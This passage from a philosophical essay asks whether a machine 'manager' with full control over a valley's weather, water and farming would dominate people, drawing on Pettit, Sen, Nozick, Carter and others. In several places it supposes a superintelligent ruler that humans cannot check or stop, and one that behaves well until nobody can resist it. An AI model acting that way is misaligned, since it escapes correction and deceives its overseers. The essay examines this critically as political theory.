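Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis replies that earlier educators mostly failed because real mothers, nurses and children were obstinate. He adds that these educators were themselves bound by the morality they passed on, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". Lewis calls this morality the Tao and believes it is objectively valid. He argues that people who could manufacture any conscience they liked would have no standard for choosing one and would end up following their impulses.

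Many philosophers would dispute Lewis's point about the Tao. Someone who doubts that morality is objective can still love her children and keep her promises, and she could design the manager with those commitments in mind. The reply about failure doesn't depend on Lewis's view of morality, because even a kind and honest generation, if it succeeded completely, would leave descendants who could not disagree with it.

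### Habermas on being somebody's design

In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) makes a narrower argument about parents who choose their children's genes. If parents push a daughter towards music by talking to her, she can later ask for their reasons, reject them and take up carpentry. She can't respond in this way to a gene they chose for her. Habermas thinks that if she resents the intention behind it, she may no longer be able to see herself as "the undivided author" of her own life. He takes from Hannah Arendt the idea that every birth is a new beginning, and suggests that people feel free partly because nobody controlled how they began.

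Habermas also thinks design would damage the relation between the designer and the designed person. In his view, moral equality requires that nobody depend irreversibly on another person, and a designed person can't design her designer. A democratic vote would not repair this, because a law imposing common goals on everyone's embryos would violate citizens' private autonomy, and a law merely permitting design would leave parents responsible for a choice their child might reject. He makes an exception for preventing extreme suffering, where parents can presume that the child would consent.

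McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, argues that none of this shows that a designed child is less free. A gene has the same effects whether parents chose it or chance did. Some effects of upbringing are permanent, while doctors may be able to alter some inherited traits. Mill had such an intensive education that acquaintances thought of him as a "made" man, until they heard him discuss Wordsworth and Byron capably. No child can change places with her parents anyway, and McConnell sees no inequality in that. New Humanist's *Getting better all the time* adds that earlier generations have always constrained later ones by deciding what world they inherit.

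These are good objections to what Habermas says about parents, and his claim about self-understanding remains a guess about how designed people would feel. But the manager differs from a parent in ways that matter to his argument. A daughter can't become her mother's mother, but she can have children of her own, and she usually outlives her parents. No villager would ever take the manager's place, and the manager need never die. Children from different homes can also compare their upbringings, whereas one designer would have shaped everyone in the valley.

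Like the design of Habermas's child, rain that arrives on a chosen date expresses somebody's intention. But the villagers would have one advantage over the child, because a manager can answer questions and change the date. If it did so whenever they gave it good reasons, much of Habermas's objection would no longer apply.

### Reversibility and independent decision-makers

Reversibility alone can't distinguish full control from the ordinary influence of one generation on the next, because earlier generations also did many things that nobody can undo, such as hunting animals to extinction or letting languages die out. It also matters who can reverse a decision. A manager might be able to restore any wood or river within a decade while the villagers could restore nothing. Even a legal right to switch the manager off every ten years would mean little if the manager had raised every voter to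 be content with it.

Having many independent decision-makers also makes it more likely that someone will accept a good new idea. Suppose that a farmer and a single manager would each dismiss such an idea nine times out of ten. If fifty farmers decide independently, the chance that all of them dismiss it is 0.9 to the power 50, or about half of one percent. This is the arithmetic behind Mill's remark that liberty provides as many "independent centres of improvement" as there are individuals. It depends on the farmers' independence, because fifty farmers who learned everything from the same manual might all dismiss the same idea.

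More decision-makers also mean more chances of disaster. If each of fifty farmers independently has a 1 percent chance of trying something that ruins the river, the chance that at least one does is almost 40 percent. Letting many people decide independently is therefore an advantage when a failed experiment hurts mainly the person who tried it, but a danger when it can hurt everyone.

A machine manager could create variety itself by giving fifty villages fifty different ways of farming. It could even choose the methods at random, so that its own judgement didn't filter them. These trials would reveal much that uniform farming would miss. But the manager would still judge them by the same targets as before, so a village that had come to care about something new would count as a success only by chance. If the villages could judge the results for themselves and keep what they liked, many people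 would again be making decisions independently, and the manager would have given up part of its control.

Control limits people's freedom to evolve most when a single decision-maker is in charge and nobody can replace it or change its aims. Writers on the long-term future call the extreme case value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the world indefinitely. Past rulers who tried to fix beliefs for ever failed partly because they died, their heirs quarrelled, and the priests and judges who interpreted their texts changed their minds. A machine that kept copies of itself and repaired errors in them would not have to age, and its objective could remain the same for as long as it had power.

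Some people would welcome a limited lock-in, such as a permanent ban on slavery. Germany's constitution already forbids amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity, but German judges still argue about what dignity requires, whereas a machine would apply one fixed definition. Most governments accepted slavery in 1700, and if they had been able to make the morality of their time permanent, they would have made slavery permanent too.

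## Living under a well-meaning manager with unchecked power

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit also uses slavery as his main example of unfreedom. He argues that even a slave with a kindly master isn't free, because the slave can do as he likes only while his master lets him.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies Pettit's idea to social media. It quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other is in a position to make.

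Suppose the valley's manager controls the food, the water and the climate, and has treated everyone well for fifty years. It lets the farmer grow rye whenever she asks. She may still word her requests to please it, and refuse to sign a neighbour's petition about the marsh, because the same manager will allocate next year's water. Hamilton points out that a slave who behaves like this is under his master's control even though the master does nothing. If the villagers trust the manager completely, they won't take these precautions, but Pettit would say this doesn't make them freer.

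Pettit doesn't object to interference that people control. If an alcoholic gives a friend the key to the whisky and can ask for it back, the friend restricts her but doesn't dominate her. The same goes for laws if citizens can effectively challenge them.

### Power that nobody can check

Whoever controls a valley's water can interfere in almost anything people do there. Pettit adds that interference must be more or less intentional. A passenger who happens to take a stranger's favourite seat spoils her plans but doesn't wrong her. Similarly, a manager that flooded a field by mistake would harm the farmer without acting as her master. It is harder to say what would count as a check on a manager's power.

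In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. As Sparrow reads Pettit, people are free under a ruler only if it must give them reasons and they can stop it when those reasons don't convince them. A friendly machine might consult the villagers about every sluice and do as they wished. But if it could defeat any attempt to stop it, they would get their way only through its good will, as the slave does.

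Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, traces the problem to the gap in ability between the machine and the people under it. Politicians can't set interest rates as well as a central bank, but they can see whether prices are rising, question the governor and change the bank's mandate. People might be unable to follow a far more capable machine's reasons, judge its results or win a dispute with it. In human institutions one of these checks can fail while the others hold, but Rost expects them to fail together under such a machine because they all depend on overseers who can judge for themselves.

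A formal right to overrule the manager would achieve little if people could not test its warnings. Suppose the villagers vote to open a sluice, and the manager warns that this will flood the lower village in nine years. They can only keep the sluice closed or risk a flood whose likelihood they cannot judge.

Greater intelligence alone, however, doesn't make a machine anyone's master. Chess programs can beat every human player, but they don't dominate anyone because they control only chess pieces. Rost has in mind a machine with binding authority, and the villagers' trouble comes from its being both more intelligent than they are and in control of the sluices. If they kept control of the sluices and used the machine as an adviser, it could still mislead them, but they could ignore it.

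Rost also answers the charge that criteria from democratic and republican theory were bound to condemn such a ruler. The same criteria give mixed results for existing institutions, and central banks largely meet the standard for accountability. This shows that the criteria don't condemn everything, but not that they suit a ruler far cleverer than its subjects. Rost concedes that Pettit's theory needs new work before anyone can apply it to such a ruler.

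Hamilton thinks digital domination has already begun. His example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, so that advertisements on the couple's other devices won't give away the surprise. The firms behind the advertisements work across borders and change their products faster than governments can regulate them. Customers can still leave these firms by closing their accounts, but they would have no way to opt out of a manager that controlled the rain.

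### Whether a machine can be a master

Hamilton discusses two philosophers, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argued in 2022 that rule by algorithm could make people freer in Pettit's sense. Domination requires somebody who dominates, and an algorithm has no will. It also leaves officials less discretion, and its judgments don't become harsher through hunger or pride. A farmer who gets the same answer whatever the day and whoever her cousin is has escaped a common indignity. As Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God*, Pettit himself suggested in 1997 that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of state he recommended.

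Sparks and Jayaram add the condition that citizens must have equal influence over the people who use an algorithm, because otherwise it may "simply transmit the will of its creators". *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that people in control of an obedient, all-powerful AI would hold more concentrated power than anyone has ever had, and that probably no human deserves that much trust. If two engineers can change the valley's targets whenever they like, they are the villagers' masters, whether or not the machine has a will. C. S. Lewis made much the same point about power over later generations.

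The engineers could give up their power by building a machine that nobody can alter and that can never want to harm anyone. Sparrow doubts that they could build it, and he isn't sure that something with such fixed desires would count as an agent. He also warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. On agency, Luck replies that a decent person can't form the desire to torture a child for fun, yet nobody doubts that she is an agent. A machine that is always kind could therefore still be an agent, and so a ruler.

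Perhaps nobody would direct the manager, because its builders had died and its targets were left over from old compromises. Languages, customs and economic systems also limit what people can do, although no one is in charge of them. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that algorithmic systems combine this reach with an agent's capacity to adapt to circumstances and individuals. A custom against rye affects everyone, but a farmer can get round it by sowing behind the barn. The manager could detect the rye within a week and cut off the farmer's water.

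It is unclear whether this counts as domination, since Pettit had people with intentions in mind. Someone who thinks a master must have a will can say that the villagers merely live in harsh conditions. But the manager could still override their choices and cancel the effects of their work, so the objection about coping wouldn't depend on any theory of machine agency.

### Exchanging a hazard for a master

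Storms and droughts restrict people without dominating them, because nobody decides when they come. A manager that prevented them would remove a hazard but subject people to a master. Suppose a farmer wants to take her rye over a mountain pass to market every October, and storms close the pass one October in five. The manager stops the storms, but it controls a barrier on the road and would lower it one October in a hundred.

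| | Chance that she can cross | Chance that nobody stops her | Can anyone stop her at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms and no manager | 80% | 100% | No |
| No storms, and a manager with unchecked power | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| No storms, and a manager the villagers can effectively overrule | 99% | 99% | No |

If every obstacle counts against freedom, the farmer's expected negative freedom rises from 80 crossings in a hundred years to 99. But most philosophers who define freedom negatively count only the obstacles that other people create. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone whose door is blocked by snow is unable to leave the house but not unfree to leave. By this definition, the farmer's negative freedom falls slightly, from 100 to 99, though she is much better able to reach the market. Under both definitions, she is now subject to a manager with unchecked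 power over her.

Control of the weather would also change which obstacles count as created by other people. Some philosophers hold that a person is unfree when somebody else is morally responsible for the obstacle in her way. Once the manager can stop every storm, each storm that reaches the pass does so because the manager, or whoever set its targets, allowed it. The farmer can then reasonably ask someone why the snow is there, even if it is no deeper than before.

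The percentages also don't show whether bad years cluster. Over ten years, storms close the pass twice on average, and the manager closes it 0.1 times. If each year's storms are independent of the last, the chance of ten closed Octobers in a row is 0.2 to the power 10, or about one in ten million. But the manager's 1 percent might be the chance that it is hostile from the start and never relents, in which case the chance of ten closed Octobers is one in a hundred.

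The villagers couldn't tell from fifty years of kindness which of these they faced. A manager with a 1 percent chance each year of turning against them would have about a three in five chance of going fifty years without doing so. Even at 6 percent a year, the chance would be about 1 in 22. A clever manager might also behave well until nobody could resist it.

### Whether only the probability matters

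Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of negative freedom, think they can explain what is wrong with the slave's position without a separate idea of non-domination. They hold that a person's freedom depends partly on how likely others are to stop her, and on which combinations of actions they would stop. For example, someone who must flatter her master before she can go to market is not free to both go to market and keep her self-respect.

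Suppose the manager lowers the barrier only against people who have complained about it, and the farmer complains one year in a hundred. The barrier hardly ever stops her, but she can never both complain and cross. With the storms, she had an 80 percent chance of crossing whether or not she complained. Carter and Kramer can therefore agree that a person may suffer a serious loss of freedom even if her average chance of being stopped is low.

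Carter and Kramer disagree with Pettit about whether a more reliable manager makes the farmer freer. If the chance that the manager ever stops her, whatever she does, falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, Carter and Kramer would say that her unfreedom almost disappears. Pettit would say that she is as unfree as before, as long as the manager could stop her and get away with it.

Philosophers who share Pettit's view, who call themselves republicans, reply with the example of a kind husband in a society that lets husbands overrule their wives. He is very unlikely to overrule his wife, but an employer who knows that he could may hesitate to hire her. A baker in the valley may likewise hesitate to order next year's rye from a farmer whom the manager can overrule. Carter and Kramer could answer that a hesitant employer is just another obstacle, and a fairly probable one.

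Pettit's requirement is also hard to state without implying that everybody is unfree. A stranger could stab anyone who walks down a street. Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner therefore say that the stranger makes people unfree only if he could attack with impunity, but some people would still get stabbed even if the police caught every attacker. A large enough group of neighbours could also overpower anybody. Frank Lovett and Pettit reply that a group dominates only if its members know one another's intentions and have an obvious way to act together, though critics object that too many groups meet this test.

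These difficulties matter less in the valley than in ordinary society. The manager can act without allies and no court can restrain it, so it dominates the villagers on all of these versions of the theory.

Sean Ingham and Lovett proposed a different test in 2019. A powerful person's possible hostility doesn't make others unfree if they can ignore it, meaning that nobody would act very differently if they learned for certain that he wasn't hostile. In a city where everyone already expects husbands not to interfere, learning this about one husband wouldn't change how anyone acts, so his wife is free. Oddly, the test would also count the valley's villagers as free if they trusted the manager completely, even if they trusted it only because it had raised them to do so.

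Critics of the test make a similar point about a dying, depressed woman whose husband could forbid her to leave the house. She has no wish to leave, so learning that he would never forbid it would change nobody's behaviour, but he would still have power over her. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer has difficulty with people who think being dominated is consistent with their best interests, as contented villagers might.

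Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, admits that his earlier criticism left unclear whether domination is just a form of negative unfreedom or a separate thing that usually accompanies it. The difference matters for full control because, if Carter and Kramer are right, a manager could reduce this part of the loss almost to nothing by being trustworthy enough, whereas on Pettit's view no amount of trustworthiness would help.

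### When the master is right

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligent machine would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. Luck argues that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, since people couldn't overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who hopes that a perfectly good God exists should therefore hesitate to conclude that domination should always be avoided.

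Luck then imagines two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In one, a machine that can't act against human interests lets the attacks happen. In the other, the machine prevents them. The second future is better, and Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons. Parents also have unchecked power over their children, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that they should keep some of it, because removing it all would destroy the intimacy that children need.

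These examples show that domination can be justified, but someone who treats it as a reason against full control that can be outweighed already accepts this. The examples also justify much less power than the manager has. A machine that stepped in only to prevent an atrocity wouldn't need to decide who gets the timber or what grows on the north slope. Parents' power over a child ends as she grows up, and in the meantime teachers and courts can restrain them. Luck also isn't confident that a friendly machine would be the right kind of master.

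### Domination and solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, is the nearest thing to a real proposal for managing everyone's climate. One method is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. The operators would have far less than full control, because they could dim sunlight slightly but couldn't choose where it rained on a given day. They would still have a good deal of power, because if they stopped suddenly after decades of spraying, much of the warming they had held back would arrive within a decade or two.

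The people most exposed to climate change often live in countries with little influence over geoengineering research. This suggests an objection along Pettit's lines, that geoengineering would put them at the mercy of whoever controlled it. The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith complicates this objection in *Who May Geoengineer*, which considers what victims of severe climate injustice may do to protect their basic rights and defends an account of political action that can justify even risky geoengineering. A country that is losing its coast already depends on what richer countries decide to burn. Its people might use geoengineering to resist the power of others as well as to gain power over them.

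Pettit's theory doesn't settle whether the emitters dominate them now. Billions of drivers and power stations have no common plan, so they don't form the kind of group that Lovett and Pettit say can dominate. A few governments whose countries produce most of the world's emissions come closer to being such a group. A single operator of a sunshade would easily qualify, which is a reason to think geoengineering could replace a scattered and partly accidental power with a concentrated one. In an outline for a sequel, *Who May Geoengineer II*, Smith writes that a legitimate global body would ideally let people decide together how to use the technology, but that such a body is unlikely to develop.

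C2G, a former initiative on the governance of climate-altering techniques, is more hopeful in *Can solar geoengineering be democratically governed?* Experts run air traffic control and power grids in democracies but remain answerable to the public, because elected representatives can remove them or decline to renew their terms. C2G calls the claim that geoengineering would favour global authoritarianism imprecise.

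The comparison with air traffic control does show that expert management is compatible with freedom. But a country's voters can remove only their own officials. A farmer in Bangladesh would have no vote on whether to renew an American or Chinese operator's term, and under Pettit's test, the people affected must themselves have a check on the operator's power.

### Krause on the domination of nature

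Pettit wrote about the domination of people, and the political theorist Sharon Krause extends the idea to the rest of nature. In *Environmental Domination* (2019), she argues that many nonhuman parts of the Earth are vulnerable to arbitrary and exploitative human power. Democracies limit what officials may do to citizens but put few limits on what people may do to a river or a herd. She accepts some use of nature, since people have to eat, but objects to use without political limits.

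In *Eco-Emancipation*, Krause (2023) also claims that dominating nature "circles back" to confine people, because they are part of nature. Poor people suffer most of the damage, but she thinks rich people are also trapped in a way of life that makes sustainable living almost impossible. For example, a well-paid commuter might want to stop burning petrol but live in a town with no buses.

Biro (2025), in *Postanthropocentric Political Theories*, explains how Krause combines two accounts of domination. The Frankfurt School, a group of German social critics, held that even privileged people could be dominated, but its account required victims to be conscious of their subordination, which excludes a river. Pettit's tradition requires only that someone live at the mercy of others. Krause wants institutions that give nonhuman nature rights and representatives.

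A slave's master could free him tomorrow by changing his mind, but no single person could free the commuter that way. Krause acknowledges that she is going beyond existing conceptions of domination, but a critic might reply that her wider one no longer distinguishes having a master from having poor public transport. Her remedy also has a difficulty that Pettit's doesn't. A river, unlike citizens, can't dismiss a representative who fails it, so its protection depends on people who check one another on its behalf.

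Reviewers admire the book but want more on practice. Thaler (2023), in a review also titled *Eco-Emancipation*, is surprised to find so little about real politics and hardly any economics. He also thinks Krause draws too much on thinkers who put humans first, such as Kant and Arendt, and too little on Val Plumwood and Murray Bookchin, who had already studied these problems in depth. Biro notes Krause's ambivalence about the state, which can limit power over nature but is itself a concentration of power. He finds the seven examples of reform at the end modest and too sketchy to support much of her argument, though he thinks readers can treat them as first steps.

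In the valley, a competent manager could run the buses and set every household's fuel use at a sustainable level. This would release the commuter from her trap, and nobody would have to live wastefully. But the manager's power over nature would turn into power over people far more directly than in Krause's own examples, because it could use the same sluices to dry out a marsh or the farm beside it.

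## Whether human freedom has value when outcomes are no better

A villager in a fully managed valley may be certain that the manager will never dry out her farm. According to premise 3 of the argument from liberty, her valley is still worse in one respect than an unmanaged valley where people are exactly as healthy, rich and contented. The farmers in the unmanaged valley would have chosen their own crops, quarrelled about the river and built a dam, and done as well as the villagers through skill and a good deal of luck.

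The valleys are equal in health, wealth and contentment, but the two sides disagree about whether freedom is part of a good life, and so about whether the valleys are equal in well-being.

### Particular freedoms and freedom as such

Ian Carter describes two ways of valuing freedom in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021). The farmer values her freedom to sow rye because she likes the bread. This is the freedom's specific value, which depends on what it lets her do. She may also value being free as such, whatever she is free to do, which Carter calls non-specific value. Money is similar, since people want savings even when they don't know what they will need to buy. According to Garnett, the distinction between specific and non-specific value is now standard among philosophers and economists.

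Freedom as such could have instrumental value, for example by leading to progress, even though nobody can tell in advance which freedoms will do so. It could have intrinsic value, used here to mean final value. Or it could have constitutive value, as part of a larger good, just as trust is part of a friendship and not merely a cause of it. Freedom might be part of a self-directed life in this way.

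In the comparison of the two valleys, freedom has no instrumental value, because the managed valley already has everything that freedom would have produced. Hayek's case for freedom rests on human ignorance, so it gives little support here. Premise 3 therefore needs one of the other two forms of value. The constitutive form is easier to believe, because many people want to run their own lives and few want a longer list of options for its own sake. But it makes freedom important only to the extent that a self-directed life is.

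The disagreement over whether freedom matters beyond its results doesn't divide left from right. The economist Amartya Sen notes in a lecture, *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987), that Milton Friedman, a champion of free markets, defended freedom mainly for its "fecundity". The socialist Oskar Lange also valued it for its results. Karl Marx and the free-market economist James Buchanan both thought freedom mattered beyond its results.

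### Fasting and starving

Economists usually judge a shopper's options by the best thing she can buy, so they would say she was no worse off if everything else disappeared from the shops. Sen thinks this overlooks a real loss. His example in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005) is Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule. Gandhi was as short of food as a famine victim, but he could have eaten. If the food had run out during his protest, he would have gone on starving but would no longer have been fasting, because fasting requires the option to eat.

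Sen writes *x*/*S* for choosing *x* from a set of options *S*. If the manager assigns the farmer the rye she would have sown anyway, she goes from rye/{rye, wheat, barley} to rye/{rye}. Her crop is the same, but choosing rye over wheat and barley is a different act from sowing the only crop allowed. The options people reject can also affect what they do. Sen says that he might choose *The Times* from among all the newspapers but refuse to read it if the government banned the others. This violates a standard axiom of rational choice, which requires someone who picks an option from a large set to pick it again from any smaller set that contains it.

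Gandhi's fast shows that an option can matter to someone who doesn't take it, but it doesn't show that losing an option always makes a person worse off. Refusing food is the point of a fast, while most decisions about what to eat don't involve a protest. Someone who eats porridge every morning, and would do so whatever was in the cupboard, doesn't obviously have a worse breakfast when the eggs run out.

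Sen's other example, which is closer to the valley, concerns a woman called Natasha who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities make her stay at home and polish other people's shoes, she can't do what she wants, and she hasn't made the decision herself. If they order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but they have still decided for her. Sen calls being able to do what she wants the opportunity aspect of freedom, and making the decision herself the process aspect. A manager that could predict every farmer's choice and order her to carry it out would preserve most of the opportunity aspect but none of the process aspect.

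Natasha's case may seem wrong partly because the authorities insult her by barking at her to obey. If the manager correctly guessed that the farmer would choose rye and just left the seed at her door, she might be grateful. Whether the manager had forced her would depend on what it would have done if she had sown wheat.

Sen's lecture says that choosing may itself be one of the valuable things people do. The philosopher G. A. Cohen attributed a stronger view to Sen, accusing him of having an "athletic" image of the person. As Pettit (2001) describes the charge in *Capability and Freedom*, Sen seems to imply that life is valuable only so far as people actively choose most of what is in it. That would be a strange view, because babies thrive on milk they didn't choose, and adults benefit from clean air without doing anything to get it. Someone who accepts the lecture's weaker claim can be glad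 of the clean air and still object to a manager that makes all her choices.

### Nozick's machines

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. A user would float in a tank for the rest of her life while the machine stimulated her brain, so that she felt she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose the programme beforehand, and once inside she would think it was all real. Nozick expected people to refuse, because they want to do things and not only to feel as if they were doing them. If they are right, a life can lack something important even if the person is content, and two valleys whose people are equally content may not be equally good.

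This doesn't show that freedom is what the managed valley lacks. The person in the tank chose her programme, but she has no real friends and writes no real novel. Somebody could refuse the tank for that reason and still be happy to live in the managed valley, where the villagers didn't choose their programme but have real friends and real bread. People may also refuse because they prefer the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay.

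Nozick also mentioned a "result machine", which is much more like full control. It would produce in the real world whatever results its user would have produced. The farmer's field would be full of rye as tall as if she had grown it herself. Nozick thought the most disturbing thing about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us". But he gave the result machine only a few lines, and how disturbing it seems depends on the task. Most people would happily let it fill in their tax returns, but not bring up their children. Full control would be like a result machine for everything that involves land, water or living things, including work that some people love.

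### Counting options

If freedom is valuable in itself, we should be able to say which valley has more of it. The best-known and simplest formal proposal, *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990), ranks sets of options by the freedom they offer. Let *A* ≽ *B* mean that set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B*, *A* ≻ *B* that it offers more, and *A* ~ *B* that they offer the same amount. The ranking satisfies three axioms.

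1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice: {*x*} ~ {*y*}.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone: {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change their order. If *x* is in neither *A* nor *B*, then *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ {*x*} ≽ *B* ∪ {*x*}.

Each axiom looks harmless, but together they leave only one possible ranking, which is to count the options:

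*A* ≽ *B* exactly when |*A*| ≥ |*B*|,

where |*A*| is the number of options in *A*.

Crops can illustrate the proof. By the first axiom, {rye} ~ {barley}, and adding wheat to both gives {rye, wheat} ~ {barley, wheat}. The first axiom also gives {wheat} ~ {oats}, and adding barley to both gives {barley, wheat} ~ {barley, oats}. Therefore {rye, wheat} ~ {barley, oats}, which means that one pair of crops offers as much freedom as a completely different pair. By the second axiom, {rye, wheat} ≻ {rye}, and adding barley to both gives {rye, wheat, barley} ≻ {rye, barley}, so three crops offer more freedom than two. Similar steps work for sets of any size.

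Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle naive. It implies that a choice between rye and white wheat offers no more freedom than a choice between red wheat and white wheat, although red and white wheat are almost the same. This happens because the third axiom ignores how similar a new option is to those already in the set. The first axiom also conflicts with Sen's example, since it treats an order to go out and an order to polish shoes as equally bad for Natasha's freedom. Other economists have proposed measuring how much the options differ, or counting only those that somebody might have a reason to choose.

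Carter objects instead that the axioms conflate freedom, choice and freedom of choice. He would measure freedom by combinations of actions, as in his dispute with Pettit. Suppose the farmer may sow rye, go to market and speak at the village meeting. If she may do these in any combination, including none, she has eight courses of action. If the manager allows at most one of the three in any year, she has four. A simple list of her options would have three items in both cases.

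The managed valley might offer more options, which is a problem for critics of full control. On her own, the farmer could grow three crops in the valley's soil and weather. With the manager's irrigation and warmer springs, she might be able to choose among twelve, including rye. If only obstacles created by other people limit freedom, the warmer springs don't make her freer. But the manager could also stop neighbours from blocking one another's gates and diverting one another's water, which would increase freedom even by this stricter definition.

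A critic will say that it matters who controls the list, but rankings of sets can't capture this. Suppose both valleys offer rye, wheat and barley, one because nobody interferes and the other because the manager permits them. The two sets are identical, so no rule based only on their contents can rank one above the other. Ryan (2012) acknowledges in the lecture slides *Freedom* that such rankings take the possible options as given and so ignore negative freedom. Carter likewise observes, in Carter and Costella's interview, that most of this work never addresses what it is to open or close an option.

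Describing the options more fully doesn't solve the problem. One could follow Sen and count "rye with permission" and "rye without permission" as different options, but there would still be three on each side. One could also count the power to change the list, which the farmers of the unmanaged valley use when they breed a new crop. That would count in their favour, but nobody knows whether it would outweigh nine extra crops. A critic who thinks control of the list matters more than its length has to defend that claim separately, for example with Pettit's idea of non-domination.

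### Doubts about freedom as such

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, and Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, argued that only particular freedoms matter. Making a street one-way restricts every driver who uses it, but Dworkin thought this violates no right, because nobody has a right to liberty as such. He thought freedom of speech is important because of what is at stake in speech. Kymlicka drew on Charles Taylor's comparison of London with communist Albania, which banned religion but had few traffic lights. If we counted the actions that each government prevented, Londoners might be less free. If that is absurd, then on this view people must care about the freedoms to worship, speak and work, and not about the total amount of freedom.

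On this view, a critic of full control has to list the specific freedoms the villagers have lost and explain why each is important. Most people would include choosing a spouse but might not include sowing rye on the north slope.

Carter agrees that if being freer meant having more valuable options, one could describe the value of each option and never mention overall freedom. But he says that Dworkin and Kymlicka considered only measures of that kind. He proposes to measure how much a person can do without judging how good any of it is, just as one can measure how much money a person has without judging what is worth buying. Matthew Kramer proposes a compromise that starts from the physical extent of the available actions and gives some of them extra weight. Carter objects that the weights make the measure depend again on the value of specific options. He also admits that his own measure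 may fit common-sense comparisons badly and need revision.

His reply shows that talk of overall freedom can be meaningful, but not that overall freedom is valuable. Carter assumed, as liberals do, that freedom is valuable as such, and worked out what measuring it would require. A sceptic who doesn't share that assumption needs another reason to value freedom. The philosopher Thomas Hurka offered one, that a choice among more options determines more. A farmer who picks rye from ten crops also decides that her field won't grow the other nine. If she were allowed to grow only rye, the other nine would be ruled out whatever she preferred. Hurka's argument gives some value even to options she would never take, and it doesn't depend on better harvests. A sceptic can reply that making a difference is worthwhile only if the difference itself is, and few people will see much achievement in not growing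 a particular crop.

Other sceptics think freedom matters only to the extent that it contributes to well-being. John Locke described a man who is carried, asleep, into a locked room with a friend he has longed to see. He wakes, is delighted and stays willingly, although he couldn't leave if he tried. Locke used the example to argue that acting willingly is different from being free, but it also supports the sceptics, because the lock doesn't seem to make the man's evening any worse.

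*Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* examines the view that a person benefits from something only if it is objectively good and she endorses it. A swim in the lake, for example, does not benefit her if she resents every minute. A manager acting for the villagers' well-being would then have to give their wishes considerable weight. But the villagers in the managed valley are content, so the manager has no such reason there. A critic could insist that endorsement counts only if the manager didn't produce it by the way it raised them. This condition is plausible, but it makes a kind of freedom part of well-being, which a sceptic of this sort may refuse to accept.

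The locked-room example is less convincing when extended from one evening to a whole life. Someone who had lived behind locked doors from birth, and always happened to want the room she was in, would have been lucky and contented but would have directed nothing. A sceptic who thinks contentment is what matters has to say that her life was no worse than that of an equally contented person who had chosen each room. That position is consistent and no thought experiment refutes it, but it is much harder to believe than the claim about the man's evening.

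### Freedom as a goal and as a constraint

Critics who say that freedom matters "apart from outcomes" could mean two things. They may mean that freedom is a good to promote alongside health and wealth. In that case a loss of freedom is a bad outcome, and "apart from outcomes" can only mean apart from other outcomes. Or they may mean that freedom is a constraint on how people may treat one another, even when violating it would do good. Nozick understood rights in the second way.

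Suppose that neighbours in the unmanaged valley block fifty of one another's plans a year by moving fences or taking too much water. A manager would end this but would itself block twenty plans a year. If all the plans matter equally and freedom is a goal, the manager is an improvement because fewer plans are blocked. If freedom is a constraint, the manager may not block those twenty plans, even to stop neighbours from blocking fifty.

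Sen finds a tension in treating freedom only as a constraint on what each person may do. If it matters that nobody blocks a farmer's gate, a passer-by should have some reason to stop a man who is blocking it, but a pure constraint only forbids the passer-by to block it himself. Sen points out that many great famines happened without a great shortage of food. Labourers and herders lost the means to buy it, and they could starve without anyone violating their rights. Someone who cared only about constraints could find nothing wrong with such a famine in an unmanaged valley. Sen proposes counting violations of freedom among the bad consequences of an action, perhaps with special weight for deliberate ones.

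But Sen doesn't think consequences for people's opportunities are all that matter. Women tend to live longer than men when both get the same care, so someone who wanted only to equalise the chance of a long life could argue for giving women less treatment. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* he says the unfairness of doing so could sensibly override that aim. A fair procedure here acts much like a constraint on what people may do to achieve a good result.

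One ground for a constraint is respect for people's ability to judge for themselves. Kramer argues that a government which takes away a sane adult's freedom for her own protection shows that it doesn't trust her to run her life. That would apply to a manager that stopped the farmer from growing rye because the bread was bad for her, but not to one that stopped her to protect a neighbour's water. So distrust can't explain everything that is wrong with full control.

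The meaning of premises 3 and 4 depends on whether freedom is a goal or a constraint. If it is a goal, premise 3 means that the managed valley contains less of something good. Defenders of management can then reply that it adds freedom in other ways, such as a choice of twelve crops instead of three or longer lives in which to make choices. Assessing premise 4 then requires weighing one amount against another, and full control might be better even if only freedom is counted.

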